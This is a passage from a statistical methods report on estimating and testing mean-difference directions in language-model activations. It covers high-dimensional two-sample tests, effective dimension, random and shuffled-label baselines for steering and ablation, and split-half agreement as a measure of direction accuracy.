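For D = 1, beating a random direction by two standard deviations raises the AUROC only from 0.504 to 0.509, which is of almost no practical use. A low held-out AUROC can come from a weak trait or from a poor estimate of the direction for a stronger one. For example, an AUROC of 0.56 fits both the true direction of a trait with D = 0.2 and a direction estimated from 450 examples per class for a trait with D = 1. More training examples would raise the AUROC only in the second case.

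An experimenter can also detect a difference by fixing a direction with the training examples and then testing it on new ones, as with any direction chosen in advance. For D = 1 and 450 training examples per class, about 240 new examples per class would show that the AUROC of 0.56 is above chance. For the weak trait with 32 training examples per class, the estimated direction captures so little of the difference that the same test would take about 51,000 new examples per class.

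The best split is roughly even between computing the direction and testing it. For the weak trait, about 1,300 examples per class for each step would give 80% power. The total of 2,600 per class is about 1.4 times the number required by the test based on length, but the result is about the particular direction the experimenter intends to use.

### The tests behind the detection threshold

Hotelling's T², from 1931, is the classical test for a difference between two mean vectors. It measures the length of the mean difference after rescaling by the inverse of the estimated noise covariance, which gives more weight to differences along axes with less noise. With n examples per class, the covariance estimate has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom, and it has no inverse if there are more dimensions than that. In 4,096 dimensions, T² therefore requires at least 2,049 examples per class, more than the 1,800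 that suffice for the test based on plain length.

*Effect of High Dimension* (Bai and Saranadasa, 1996) showed that T² also performs badly when there are only slightly more examples than that minimum. Let y be the number of dimensions divided by the degrees of freedom. The formula for the power of T² contains an extra factor of √(1 − y), which shrinks towards zero as y approaches 1. T² loses power because the estimated covariance makes some axes look much noisier than others, even when the noise is equal in all dimensions. At y = 0.93, the value in the paper's simulation, the largest estimated variance is about 3,039 times the smallest, so inverting the covariance gives enormous weight to axes whose estimated variance is small only by chance. For the weak trait, T² would need about 3,100 examples per class for 80% power.

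Their remedy was to drop the inverse. They took the squared length of the mean difference, subtracted an estimate of the part due to noise, and divided the result by its estimated standard deviation. Without a trait, this ratio approaches a standard normal distribution as the sample size and the number of dimensions grow together, so a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. The proof allows non-Gaussian noise but requires the largest noise variance along any direction to be small compared with √tr(Σ²), which rules out noise dominated by a few directions.

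Chen and Qin, in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, removed the requirement that the number of dimensions and the sample size grow in proportion. The requirement came from the products of examples with themselves, which Bai and Saranadasa had offset rather than removed. Without them, the statistic is

U = (average of a⁺ᵢ · a⁺ⱼ) + (average of a⁻ᵢ · a⁻ⱼ) − 2 × (average of a⁺ᵢ · a⁻ⱼ)

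The averages within a class run over all pairs of different examples, and the last average runs over all pairs with one example from each class. Chen and Qin also allow the two classes to have different noise covariances. For equal class sizes and a common covariance, the power against a weak signal is

power ≈ Φ(−1.64 + n|δ|²/√(8 tr(Σ²)))

The test has power beyond its false-alarm rate as long as n|δ|²/√tr(Σ²) does not shrink to zero as the sample size and dimension grow. With unit noise in every dimension, tr(Σ²) is d, and the ratio becomes n|δ|²/√d, the formula used for the threshold. If the noise is unequal across dimensions, √tr(Σ²) replaces √d, so d alone can be misleading about how many examples are needed.

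Although their formulas look different, the two tests use the same unbiased estimate of |δ|², as Hu and Bai (2015) point out in *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance*. Simple algebra confirms this for equal class sizes. The tests differ in how they estimate the standard deviation, and Hu and Bai think Chen and Qin's test did better in simulations because it estimates the standard deviation better.

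Ramdas and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian noise that is equal in all dimensions, a better test cannot avoid the factor of √d. In high dimensions, no test can guarantee higher power against every possible direction of δ, and even the constant in the formula is the best possible. A test can still do better against some directions by doing worse against others. Hu and Bai describe one by Cai and colleagues that uses the largest difference in any single coordinate, after adjusting for correlations. This test has more power when only a few coordinates differ between the classes.

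Ramdas and colleagues also studied two popular tests for any difference between two distributions, including a difference in spread. One uses the distances between examples, and the other uses a Gaussian kernel, a similarity score that falls with distance. In high dimensions, both detect a difference in means as well as Chen and Qin's test does. But Chen and Qin's test is easier to interpret for a mean-difference direction, because a positive result from either of the others could come from a difference in spread alone.

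Computing time is a poor reason to use less of the data. Ramdas and colleagues give a formula for the power of a fast version that uses each example only once instead of comparing all pairs. By that formula, the weak trait would need about 3.2 million examples per class rather than 1,800. Chen and Qin's statistic doesn't require a slow loop over pairs, because the sum of all dot products between different examples in a class equals the squared length of the sum of their activations minus the sum of their individual squared lengths.

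With very few examples, the normal approximation gives too many false alarms. Li (2022), in *Finite Sample t-Tests for High-Dimensional Means*, simulated the one-sample version of Chen and Qin's test, which applies to differences within contrast pairs. At a nominal 5% level and with no true difference, the false alarm rate was 11% to 15% with 4 examples and 6% to 9% with 6. By 15 examples it was usually close to 5%. The rate for Li's own version stayed between 4% and 7% throughout, and that version works with as few as 3 examples. It treats the products between different examples as separate observations, since they are almost independent in high dimensions. Sixteen pairs give 120 such products, enough to estimate the noise in the statistic quite well.

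### The correction to Chen and Qin's power formula

The variance of U is the sum of two terms: 8 tr(Σ²)/n², which comes from noise multiplied by noise and is present even without a trait, and 8 δᵀΣδ/n, which comes from noise multiplied by the signal. If the noise is equal in every direction, the second term is larger when nD² exceeds d. Chen and Qin gave one power formula for weak signals, where the first term dominates, and another for strong signals, where the second does. But their formula for strong signals divides |δ|² by the standard deviation from the first term instead of the second.

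Ramdas and colleagues found the mistake and confirmed it with Chen and Qin by email. They also give a single formula that covers both cases. For equal noise it is

power ≈ Φ(−1.64 × √(d/(d + nD²)) + nD²/√(8(d + nD²)))

For strong signals, this becomes roughly Φ(D√(n/8)), so the argument of Φ grows with the square root of n, rather than in proportion to n as in Chen and Qin's formula.

The correction hardly affects the detection threshold. In 4,096 dimensions, 80% power requires nD² of about 450, which is far below d, so the signal still counts as weak. The full formula raises the requirement for the weak trait by about 2%, from 1,800 examples per class to about 1,830. When nD² reaches 4,096, the power is practically 100% under either formula. Hu and Bai also note that the power tends to 1 for strong signals in any case, so the mistake changes only how quickly it does so.

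### When noise reduces a classifier to guessing

Noise in the class averages can ruin a classifier even when the classes barely overlap. *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proved this for a classifier that rescales each coordinate by its own noise, projects a new example onto the mean difference and checks which side of the midpoint between the class averages it falls on. When all coordinates are equally noisy, this is an ordinary mean-difference probe with its threshold at the midpoint.

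Their theorem applies when the sample size and the number of dimensions both grow, with the dimensions growing faster but not exponentially faster. In the notation used here, the worst-case error rate tends to 50% if D²√(n/d) tends to zero. D can still grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the fourth root of d/n. If it does, the true direction separates the classes perfectly in the limit, while the estimated direction does no better than chance in the worst case.

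With equal noise and equal class sizes, Fan and Fan's expression for the accuracy reduces to Φ(D × cosine / 2), which follows the same logic as the AUROC formula. The cosine comes from the angle formula. If D = 6, the true direction classifies 99.9% of new examples correctly. With 20 training examples per class, the estimated direction classifies 80% correctly in 4,096 dimensions. Joining the activations from 32 layers into one vector of 131,072 numbers lowers the accuracy to 56% if the extra layers add only noise.

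Yet in both cases the estimate's cosine is 18 to 19 times that of a typical random direction. Fan and Fan's theorem assumes that nD² grows without limit, so this advantage over a random direction also grows without limit. These results are consistent because a random direction is such a low standard to beat. In a second theorem, Fan and Fan show that almost every random direction classifies no better than guessing if D² is small compared with d and the noise variances are not too uneven.

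Unequal class sizes also shift the midpoint threshold in favour of the larger class, because the average of the smaller class contains more noise and is therefore longer. Fan and Fan's formula includes a term for this shift. For the weak trait in 4,096 dimensions, with 200 examples in one class and 100 in the other, the probe would assign about 90% of new examples to the larger class, whichever class they came from. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would not reveal the problem. Using equal class sizes or setting the threshold on separate data avoids it.

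Fan and Fan's remedy is to rank the coordinates by how clearly the two classes differ on each and use only the best ones. In a later review, *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2009) explain that the signal stops growing once the classifier includes every useful coordinate, but the penalty for noise keeps growing with the square root of the number of coordinates. Selection helps if the trait is concentrated in a few coordinates, but a direction in a residual stream may be spread over thousands.

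Estimation noise matters little when the trait is strong enough. Fan and Lv cite a result by Hall, Pittelkow and Ghosh (2008) that the error of a related distance-based classifier tends to zero if D⁴/d grows without limit, so D has to be well above the fourth root of d, which is 8 for 4,096 dimensions. At D = 16, roughly the strength estimated for the slower-converging datasets in Braun's experiment, two examples per class would give a mean-difference probe an accuracy of about 97% if the noise were equal in all dimensions.

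## Which random direction is a fair comparison?

The random directions in the comparisons so far were equally likely to point anywhere in the activation space, so two of them have a typical cosine of 1/√d. But activations in a real network vary far more along some directions than others, and the sampling error in a mean difference lies mostly along the high-variance ones. Two vectors that contain only noise can therefore easily have a cosine of 0.2 or 0.3, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a shared trait when compared with 1/√d.

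### Effective dimension

The effective dimension r measures how widely the noise is spread:

r = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

Many papers call r the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that r equals d when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when a single direction holds all of it. A few noisy directions are enough to make r small. If one direction holds a share p of the total variance, r cannot exceed 1/p², however many dimensions share the rest. A direction with 10% of the variance limits r to 100, and one with half limits it to 4.

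The same paper subtracts the average activation before computing r, because otherwise the large offset that all activations share dominates the result. For a mean-difference direction, Σ should be the covariance within each class, or the covariance of the pair differences if the data are contrast pairs.

### How much two noise directions resemble each other

Suppose u and w are mean differences computed from two separate sets of examples, and neither set contains a trait. Each vector averages zero over repeated samples and has covariance C = 2Σ/n. Rotate the axes so that the coordinates of each vector are uncorrelated, with variances c₁, c₂, …, c_d. The dot product u·w is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The product for coordinate k averages zero and has variance c_k², so the average of (u·w)² is the sum of the c_k², which is tr(C²). Each vector has an average squared length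 of tr C. Dividing gives

average of cos² ≈ tr(C²) / (tr C)² = 1/r

The cosines therefore have a standard deviation of about 1/√r. The factor 2/n cancels, so using more examples doesn't make noise directions less alike. The formula replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which overstates the spread when one direction dominates the variance. If one direction holds half the variance and thousands of others share the rest, r is 4 and the formula gives 0.5, but the true standard deviation is 0.34 (own calculation, Gaussian noise).

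Directions made by shuffling the labels of a single dataset are slightly more alike than this. Two random relabellings of N examples can agree by chance on more or less than half of the labels, which adds about 1/N to the average squared cosine (own calculation). With 100 examples per class, the standard deviation of the cosine is at least 0.07, even if the noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions, compared with 0.016 for uniformly random vectors.

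### Measured values

Recent measurements of r are in the tens or lower. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer transformers with d = 768 and computed the participation ratio of the residual stream at each layer. It fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last layer. Researchers often take steering vectors from middle layers, where r was lowest in these models.

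The effective dimension also stays small in much larger models. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda removed the direction of the token the model was about to predict, then looked for the directions along which prompts differed most. For prompts with simple one-token answers, the subspace of these directions had a single-digit effective dimension. Adding the predicted token's direction and the next group of high-variance directions brought the total to fewer than 20. The remaining variation was spread more widely, but its participation ratio was still only 28 to 64.

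These values depend on the text, since a set of similar prompts varies in fewer ways than a broad sample of writing. Using few examples also lowers the estimate, which can never exceed the number of examples minus one. Neither study measured the covariance within the classes of a particular steering dataset, so r should be computed separately for each dataset.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether a model can detect that someone has added a concept vector to its activations. The study used vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, where d is 5,376. Each vector was the activation for a prompt asking about the concept, minus the average activation for 100 unrelated words. The cosines between pairs of these vectors had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times the 0.014 expected for uniformly random vectors.

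A spread of 0.281 would imply r ≈ 13 if the concept vectors were random draws from one distribution. But much of the spread comes from real relations between concepts, so 13 is not an estimate of meaningless noise in Gemma. The 500 words span 20 semantic categories, so some are closely related. The vectors' main axis of variation, which accounts for 18.4% of the variance, roughly separates concrete, factual concepts from abstract or uncertain ones.

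Variation that is meaningful for one purpose can still be sampling noise for another. If someone computes a politeness direction from unpaired texts on many topics, the differences between topics are part of Σ. By chance, one group will contain slightly more text about cooking or law than the other, and the error will point along those topics' directions.

### Detecting a difference when the noise is unequal

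The number of examples needed to detect a difference without a direction to test depends on √tr(Σ²), which is T/√r. Substituting this into the power formula for Chen and Qin's test gives, for 80% power at the 5% level,

n ≈ 3.5 / (SNR × √r)

An estimate still needs n = 1/SNR to reach a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction, whatever the value of r. The table keeps the SNR of the weak trait (D = 0.5 in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions) and changes only how the noise is spread. Its values are exact for r equally noisy directions with a known noise level (own calculation).

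| Effective dimension r | Typical cosine between two noise directions | Examples per class to detect a difference | Examples per class for a cosine of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 1,800 | 33,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 13,000 | 33,000 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 34,000 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 53,000 | 33,000 |

At r = 20, detection and accuracy take about the same number of examples. The short formula gives 26,000 for detection, which is too low because the normal approximation behind it is inaccurate when a few directions dominate. The wide gap between detection and accuracy under equal noise largely disappears at effective dimensions like those measured in residual streams, so clear detection of a difference also suggests that the direction is reasonably accurate. These figures apply to tests based on the plain length of the mean difference. If δ lies outside the noisy directions, a test that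 gives those directions less weight can detect it with fewer examples.

### Three baselines

The easiest random direction to make is a uniformly random one, produced by drawing d independent standard normal numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to the required length. Comparing against it tests whether a direction does better than one chosen without any knowledge of the network. Almost any mean difference will pass this test, even one computed from meaningless labels, because it lies among the directions along which the activations vary.

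A random vector with the activations' covariance removes this advantage. It can be generated without computing Σ, by subtracting each class's average from its examples, multiplying each result by an independent standard normal number and adding the products. This baseline shows whether a direction has a larger effect than typical variation in the same activations. The comparison can be too strict, because typical variation includes topic, language and style, which may affect the model's output more than a subtle trait does. The direction for a real trait could therefore be accurately estimated and still have a smaller effect than the baseline. If the class averages are not subtracted, the difference between the classes counts as variation and the baseline contains some of the trait.

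To make a shuffled-label direction, the experimenter randomly reassigns the labels, or for contrast pairs swaps the members of randomly chosen pairs, and then repeats the whole procedure. Comparing it with the real direction tests whether the labels matter, given the same examples and method. The shuffled direction most closely matches the noise in the real estimate, but the comparison does not rule out confounds. If the polite texts are also longer, shuffling breaks the labels' link with both length and politeness, so the real direction can outperform the shuffled one because of either property.

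Shuffled-label directions can also contain much of the real one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much in *SteerCheck*. They built a steering vector from 128 contrast pairs in Qwen3-14B to make the model less sycophantic, and compared it with 320 vectors from each of three random families. The first family was uniformly random. The second consisted of random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations varied most. For the third, they randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference, which is the same as swapping the pair's labels. They scaled every vector to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The steering vector shifted the model's preference between answers by 4.23.

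| Random family | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | 95th percentile of effect | Draws with a larger effect than the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Within the top eight directions | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

If the steering vector lay entirely within the eight directions, its cosines would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The observed value in the middle row, 0.338, implies that about nine tenths of the vector's squared length lies within them (own calculation). A vector like this would easily stand out from uniformly random ones even if it had nothing to do with sycophancy.

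The four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they pointed in largely the same direction. Every pair difference contains δ, and random shuffling usually keeps the sign of slightly more pairs than it flips, or the reverse, so some of δ survives. The surviving part and the noise around it both shrink as 1/√n, so the cosine's typical size does not depend on n. Luo and colleagues estimate the cosine's standard deviation as the root-mean-square component of the pair differences along the steering vector, divided by their root-mean-square length. This estimate was 0.606 in this case, but it would be about 0.09 for 128 pairs of pure noise spread across many dimensions (own calculation).

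Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, simulated shuffles never gave a standard deviation below 0.44, though all the models came from two related Qwen series and others may differ. Shuffled labels are therefore a severe test for a strong trait, and if the real direction performs worse than a few shuffled vectors, that is weak evidence against it. Reporting the shuffled vectors' cosines with the real direction shows how much they overlap with it. Flipping exactly half the pairs would cancel δ completely, but it would exclude most of the possible relabellings. For the weak trait, δ is such a small part of each difference that the amount left in the shuffled vectors hardly matters.

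### A cosine of 0.05

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared their cosines with those expected between uniformly random vectors. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and built vectors to make the models' written reasoning mention the cue. To see whether vectors for different cues pointed the same way, they took the standard deviation of a chance cosine to be 1/√d, which is 0.016 to 0.020 in their models. They concluded that any cosine above 0.05 in absolute value was beyond three standard deviations. Even using this formula, 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations in the smallest model, where d is 2,560.

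The bigger problem is that these vectors are differences between averages of real activations, some from as few as 41 examples in the smaller class. If their noise had an effective dimension r of 20, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.22, and a cosine of 0.05 would be unremarkable. Nobody has reported r for these data. Some vectors also came from different layers, where the noise may lie along different directions, which would make chance cosines smaller.

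Some of the results would probably hold up against a fairer baseline. In Gemma-3 12B, the only model in which steering worked reliably, three of the four cue vectors had cosines of 0.49, 0.65 and 0.82 with one another. At r = 20, these would be 2.2, 2.9 and 3.7 standard deviations from zero. The fourth vector's cosines with the others, from −0.13 to −0.20, would be within the range expected by chance, although under the 1/√d rule they are eight or more standard deviations from zero.

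Nguyen and colleagues note, but do not interpret, a cosine of −0.84 between two cue vectors in Gemma-3 4B. This is harder to explain, because two vectors for the same trait should not point in nearly opposite directions. Noise could explain it if one very noisy direction dominates both vectors. Each vector's error is equally likely to point either way along that direction, so cosines near 1 and −1 are both common. A confound could also explain it. For example, answers that mention the cue might be longer for one cue and shorter for the other. Shuffling the labels separately for each cue and recomputing the cosines would help distinguish these explanations, and would need no new model runs if the activations had been saved.

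The paper's main finding, that vectors built for one cue often work for another, comes from the models' behaviour and doesn't depend on these cosines. The same caution applies to the text and image vectors that Zeng and colleagues compared. At r = 20, the cosine of 0.47 between their text and image vectors for emotion would be about two standard deviations from zero instead of 30.

### Removing a direction

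Ablation removes a direction instead of adding it. For a direction u of length 1, it replaces each activation h with h − (h·u)u, so nothing is left along u. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used it to check that mean-difference directions carried the concepts they were named after. The study covered 17 concepts in 29 models, with about 250 contrast pairs per concept. Ablating the concept direction reduced the separation between the two classes at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a uniformly random direction. The concept direction had a larger effect than all ten random directions in each of 472 combinations of model and concept.

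Removing a random direction was almost certain to have little effect. Removing a direction u reduces the squared distance between the class averages by a fraction equal to the squared cosine between u and their difference. For a uniformly random u in d dimensions, that fraction averages 1/d. The models had between 512 and 5,120 dimensions, so the average ranged from 0.195% down to 0.020%. Henry acknowledges this in the paper's second version and no longer treats the median ratio between the two effects, 2,552, as a measure of effect size, because the ratio roughly doubled whenever the model's width doubled.

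Henry still relies on the concept direction's perfect record against ten random directions, arguing that it refutes the idea that removing any direction would destroy the separation. It does, but geometry had already made that idea implausible. The record also excludes 21 combinations in which ablating the concept direction did not reduce the separation. In the remaining combinations, even a small reduction is enough for the concept direction to beat ten random directions whose effect is almost zero.

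A noise direction drawn from the activations would be a stricter comparison. Its average squared cosine with the concept direction is the share of the total noise variance that lies along the concept direction. If the concept lies among 20 equally noisy directions, that share is 5%, and ablating the noise direction would typically bring the class averages about 2.5% closer together (own calculation). This is far below 66.3%, so Henry's conclusion would probably hold, though the ratio would be in the tens instead of the thousands. Any such test should measure the separation on held-out data, because ablating a mean difference removes the whole gap between the class averages at that layer on the examples used to compute it, even if the gap was pure noise.

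### Random controls for steering

In steering experiments, researchers usually give the random vector the same length as the real one, because adding a longer vector disturbs a model more. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. When they added each concept's raw mean difference at a fixed multiple, without putting the vectors on a common scale, concepts seemed to become easier to steer as models grew. But the raw vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the typical activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the strength of the steering differed between models.

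Their audit follows four rules. Researchers choose the layer, strength and direction on one part of the data and score them on another. They rescale every direction to length 1, then add it to the activation at a fixed fraction of the activation's length. The direction for a target such as Paris must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about a control such as Tokyo. The Tokyo direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither. Researchers also compare the scores with results from shuffled labels or pseudo-concepts, and report confidence intervals.

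Under these rules, steering had a significant effect at every model size. There was no significant trend across the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although a moderate upward trend remained possible. The share of concepts that passed ranged from 25% to 88% across models when the layer and strength were fixed by hand, and from 71% to 100% when they were chosen using separate concepts. The Tokyo direction is a better control for sampling noise than a random vector because it comes from the same procedure and has the same kind of error. It also shows that the effect depends on which concept the experimenter chose.

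Vectors of equal length may affect a model very differently depending on their direction. Luo and colleagues therefore matched vectors by how much they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. At matched strength, one in twenty uniformly random vectors shifted the answer preference by at least 2.35, more than half the effect of the steering vector. A random vector can thus have a substantial effect on behaviour even when it barely overlaps with the steering vector.

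A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, and for small steps their effects cancel, so the average effect of many random vectors is near zero however large the individual effects are. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 for real steering vectors over 109 settings and averages near zero for three kinds of control: vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors matched for their effect on unrelated prompts. Judging how often chance would match the real vector also requires the spread of the control effects.

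Estimating that spread takes many draws. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors of equal length, and its main averages barely changed between them. One standardised effect ranged from 4.84 to 5.06. Five draws are enough for an average like this, but not for estimating how often a random vector would have an unusually large effect. Even a meaningless direction has a 1 in 11 chance of beating ten others drawn from the same distribution. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 draws per control, so it treats its 97.5th percentiles as descriptive. Luo and colleagues found that 100 draws were too few for their threshold of 1% across three families, and used 320.

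Random vectors can also have nearly as much effect as the real direction on a difficult task. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compared the largest drop in accuracy from steering along a trained classifier's direction with the average drop from 20 random unit vectors. The ratio was 10.8 on synthetic data and 2.7 on a sentiment task, but only 1.3 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Comparing a maximum with an average may favour the real direction, so the ratio of 1.3 is weak evidence that this direction has more effect than a random one.

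*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ablated the refusal direction, a mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, in five models. The models became better at detecting an added concept vector, and the gap between correct detections and false alarms widened by up to 14.6 percentage points in the least affected model and up to 58.2 in the most affected. Ablating a random direction matched for magnitude instead left the gap at or below its original level in most settings. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the model by that amount. It doesn't show that the labels "harmful" and "harmless" were essential, because another mean difference from the same instructions might have had a similar effect. Shuffling the labels and repeating the ablation would test this.

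## What does agreement between two halves of the data show?

The true direction in a real network is unknown, but we can check whether an estimate of it repeats. Split-half agreement is the cosine between the mean-difference directions computed from two random halves of the examples, averaged over many random splits. It estimates how much of the direction is sampling noise, and a short formula converts it into an estimated cosine between the full-sample direction and the true one. A high value doesn't show that the direction represents the trait, because a confound in the examples would affect both halves.

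### From agreement to accuracy

With n examples per class in total, each half has n/2 per class. The direction from each half is δ plus an error whose expected squared length is 4T/n, twice the 2T/n for the full sample. The two errors are independent, so the noise terms in the dot product of the two directions average zero and only |δ|² remains. Dividing by the expected squared length of each direction gives the expected agreement:

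a ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + 4T/n)

The full-sample direction has a squared cosine of |δ|²/(|δ|² + 2T/n) with the true direction. Solving the formula for a gives 2T/n = |δ|²(1 − a)/(2a), and substituting this gives

cosine with the true direction ≈ √(2a / (1 + a))

The fraction under the root is the Spearman-Brown correction, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how reliable a psychological test would be if it were longer. Here it predicts the agreement between directions from two independent samples, each as large as the full dataset. Its square root is the predicted agreement between one of these noisy directions and the true one.

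For example, a = 0.10 gives 0.2/1.1 = 0.18, and the square root is 0.43. For a = 0.87, the same steps give 0.93 and 0.96. The table lists more values. These values and all unsourced figures below are this report's own calculations.

| Split-half agreement a | Expected agreement between two full-size samples | Full-sample direction's cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
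| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The direction is always more accurate than the raw agreement indicates, because noise in two directions, each computed from only half the data, lowers the agreement.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derived the formula for the agreement a with equal noise in every dimension, where it becomes 1/(1 + 4d/(nD²)), and checked it by simulation. Across eleven combinations of n, d and D, the average simulated cosine was within 0.0015 of the prediction. Varshney then tested the formula on real activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Agreement at six layers ranged from 0.979 to 0.994, within 0.0008 of the formula. The formula depends only on the total variance of the noise, so this match doesn't show that the noise was equal in every dimension.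 D was between 33 and 61, so this contrast is far stronger than the weak trait used as an example so far. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so δ includes anything else that distinguishes those datasets.

For the weak trait, with 100 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, the expected agreement is 0.0015. The formula correctly converts this to a cosine of 0.055, but the agreement is too small to measure, because chance alone moves the cosine between two halves by about 0.016.

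### What the conversion assumes

Neuroscientists use the same formula to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect model of the brain could achieve with noisy recordings. They repeat each stimulus several times, average the responses within each half of the repetitions, and correlate the two averages. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) worked out when this estimate is accurate, and most of their conditions also apply to mean-difference directions.

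The errors in the two halves must be independent. Maier and colleagues note that noise shared between recordings inflates the estimate, because the method counts it as signal. For text, near-duplicates and examples on the same topic therefore belong in the same half. The halves must also not overlap, so that pure noise gives an average agreement of zero. A subset compared with the full sample that contains it shows positive agreement on average even when the data are pure noise.

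Both halves must also estimate the same δ with about the same amount of noise. A slight difference in size between the halves matters little. If δ differs between topics, however, the method counts this variation as error. That is correct for a researcher who wants a direction that holds for topics in general, but it underestimates the direction's accuracy for one who cares only about the topics in the dataset. Maier and colleagues found the equivalent underestimate when the brain's response itself varies between repetitions.

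The formula also works only when the noise is spread over many dimensions. At an effective dimension of 20, two noise directions typically have a cosine of about 0.22, so an agreement of 0.10 from a single split would be no evidence of a signal, even though the formula converts it to 0.43.

When agreement is low, a small error in it can change the converted cosine a lot. Raising a from 0.02 to 0.10 raises the converted cosine from 0.20 to 0.43. A negative agreement can't be converted, because 2a/(1 + a) is then negative and has no real square root. In simulated recordings with weak signals, Maier and colleagues found that replacing negative values with zero biased the result upward. They advise applying 2a/(1 + a) to each split, averaging the corrected values, and then taking the square root. For weak directions, averaging the cosines before applying the formula may be safer. For example,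 two splits with cosines of 0.2 and −0.2 average to zero, but their corrected values average −0.08.

### Sentiment directions in three languages

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured split-half agreement for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each language had 100 contrast pairs, four on each of 25 topics, and each pair consisted of a pleased message and an annoyed message. The models were Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B, and AfroLlama V1.

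Ten topics were used to choose the layer with the highest agreement, and the other fifteen were used to measure agreement at that layer. Measuring it on the same ten topics could have overstated the agreement, because the chosen layer may have scored highest partly by luck. Each split put seven of the fifteen topics in one half and eight in the other. All four pairs on a topic stayed together, so the halves had 28 and 32 pairs. The agreement is the average over 100 random splits.

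They also trained a logistic regression probe, a linear classifier, on the pairs from the ten selection topics and tested it on the other fifteen topics. The table shows the range across the four models for texts by native writers, using activations from the final token.

| Language | Split-half agreement | Implied cosine with the true direction | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.967–1.000 |
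| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.767–0.867 |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 | 0.43–0.76 | 0.625–0.742 |

English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest in every model. Said and colleagues redivided the topics between layer selection and evaluation in twenty ways, and the order stayed the same in all 77 cases where every language had a usable layer. These cases are not independent, because they reuse the same 100 pairs per language. When the activations were averaged over all tokens instead, the order held in 56 of 65 cases.

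The three languages also differ in tokens per word, from about 1.1 in English to almost 3 in Yoruba. Said and colleagues don't claim that this causes the difference in agreement. Three languages are too few to separate its effect from those of other factors, such as how much text in each language the models were trained on.

Agreement also indicates how much more data a direction needs. If the noise keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, reaching a cosine C with the true direction takes about

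n × (1 − a)/(2a) × C²/(1 − C²)

pairs, where n is the current number. In Gemma 4 E2B, 60 Yoruba pairs gave an agreement of 0.101, so a cosine of 0.9 would take about 1,100 pairs, on correspondingly more topics. This figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the agreement runs from −0.100 to 0.302. At its upper end, about 300 pairs would be enough. At its lower end, there is no sign of a direction to estimate.

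### How a probe can succeed where the direction does not repeat

At that same layer of Gemma 4 E2B, the probe classified 62.5% of the Yoruba messages correctly, with an interval from 54.2% to 71.7%. This accuracy is compatible with the agreement result. It is also modest, since chance is 50% for accuracy and zero for agreement. More importantly, a classifier can use a direction that is mostly noise, because the noise tends to be nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes.

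For a trait with D = 5.5 in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, with 60 examples per class, the expected split-half agreement is only 0.10, and the full-sample direction has a cosine of 0.43 with the true one. The true direction would classify 99.7% of new examples correctly. Along the estimated direction, the classes are 43% as far apart, which is still enough to classify 88% correctly.

Another possible reason is that several different directions can separate the same two classes. Said and colleagues suggest that samples on different topics may contain different clues to sentiment, so that each sample gives a different direction that still predicts sentiment fairly well, but their experiment doesn't test this. Their probe came from different topics and a different method than the directions whose agreement they measured. Its accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain information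 about sentiment, but not that the mean-difference direction is accurate.

Anyone who wants to steer the model with the direction, or compare it with another one, needs the two halves of the data to give similar directions. Accuracy on held-out data is enough to judge a probe used only to classify text.

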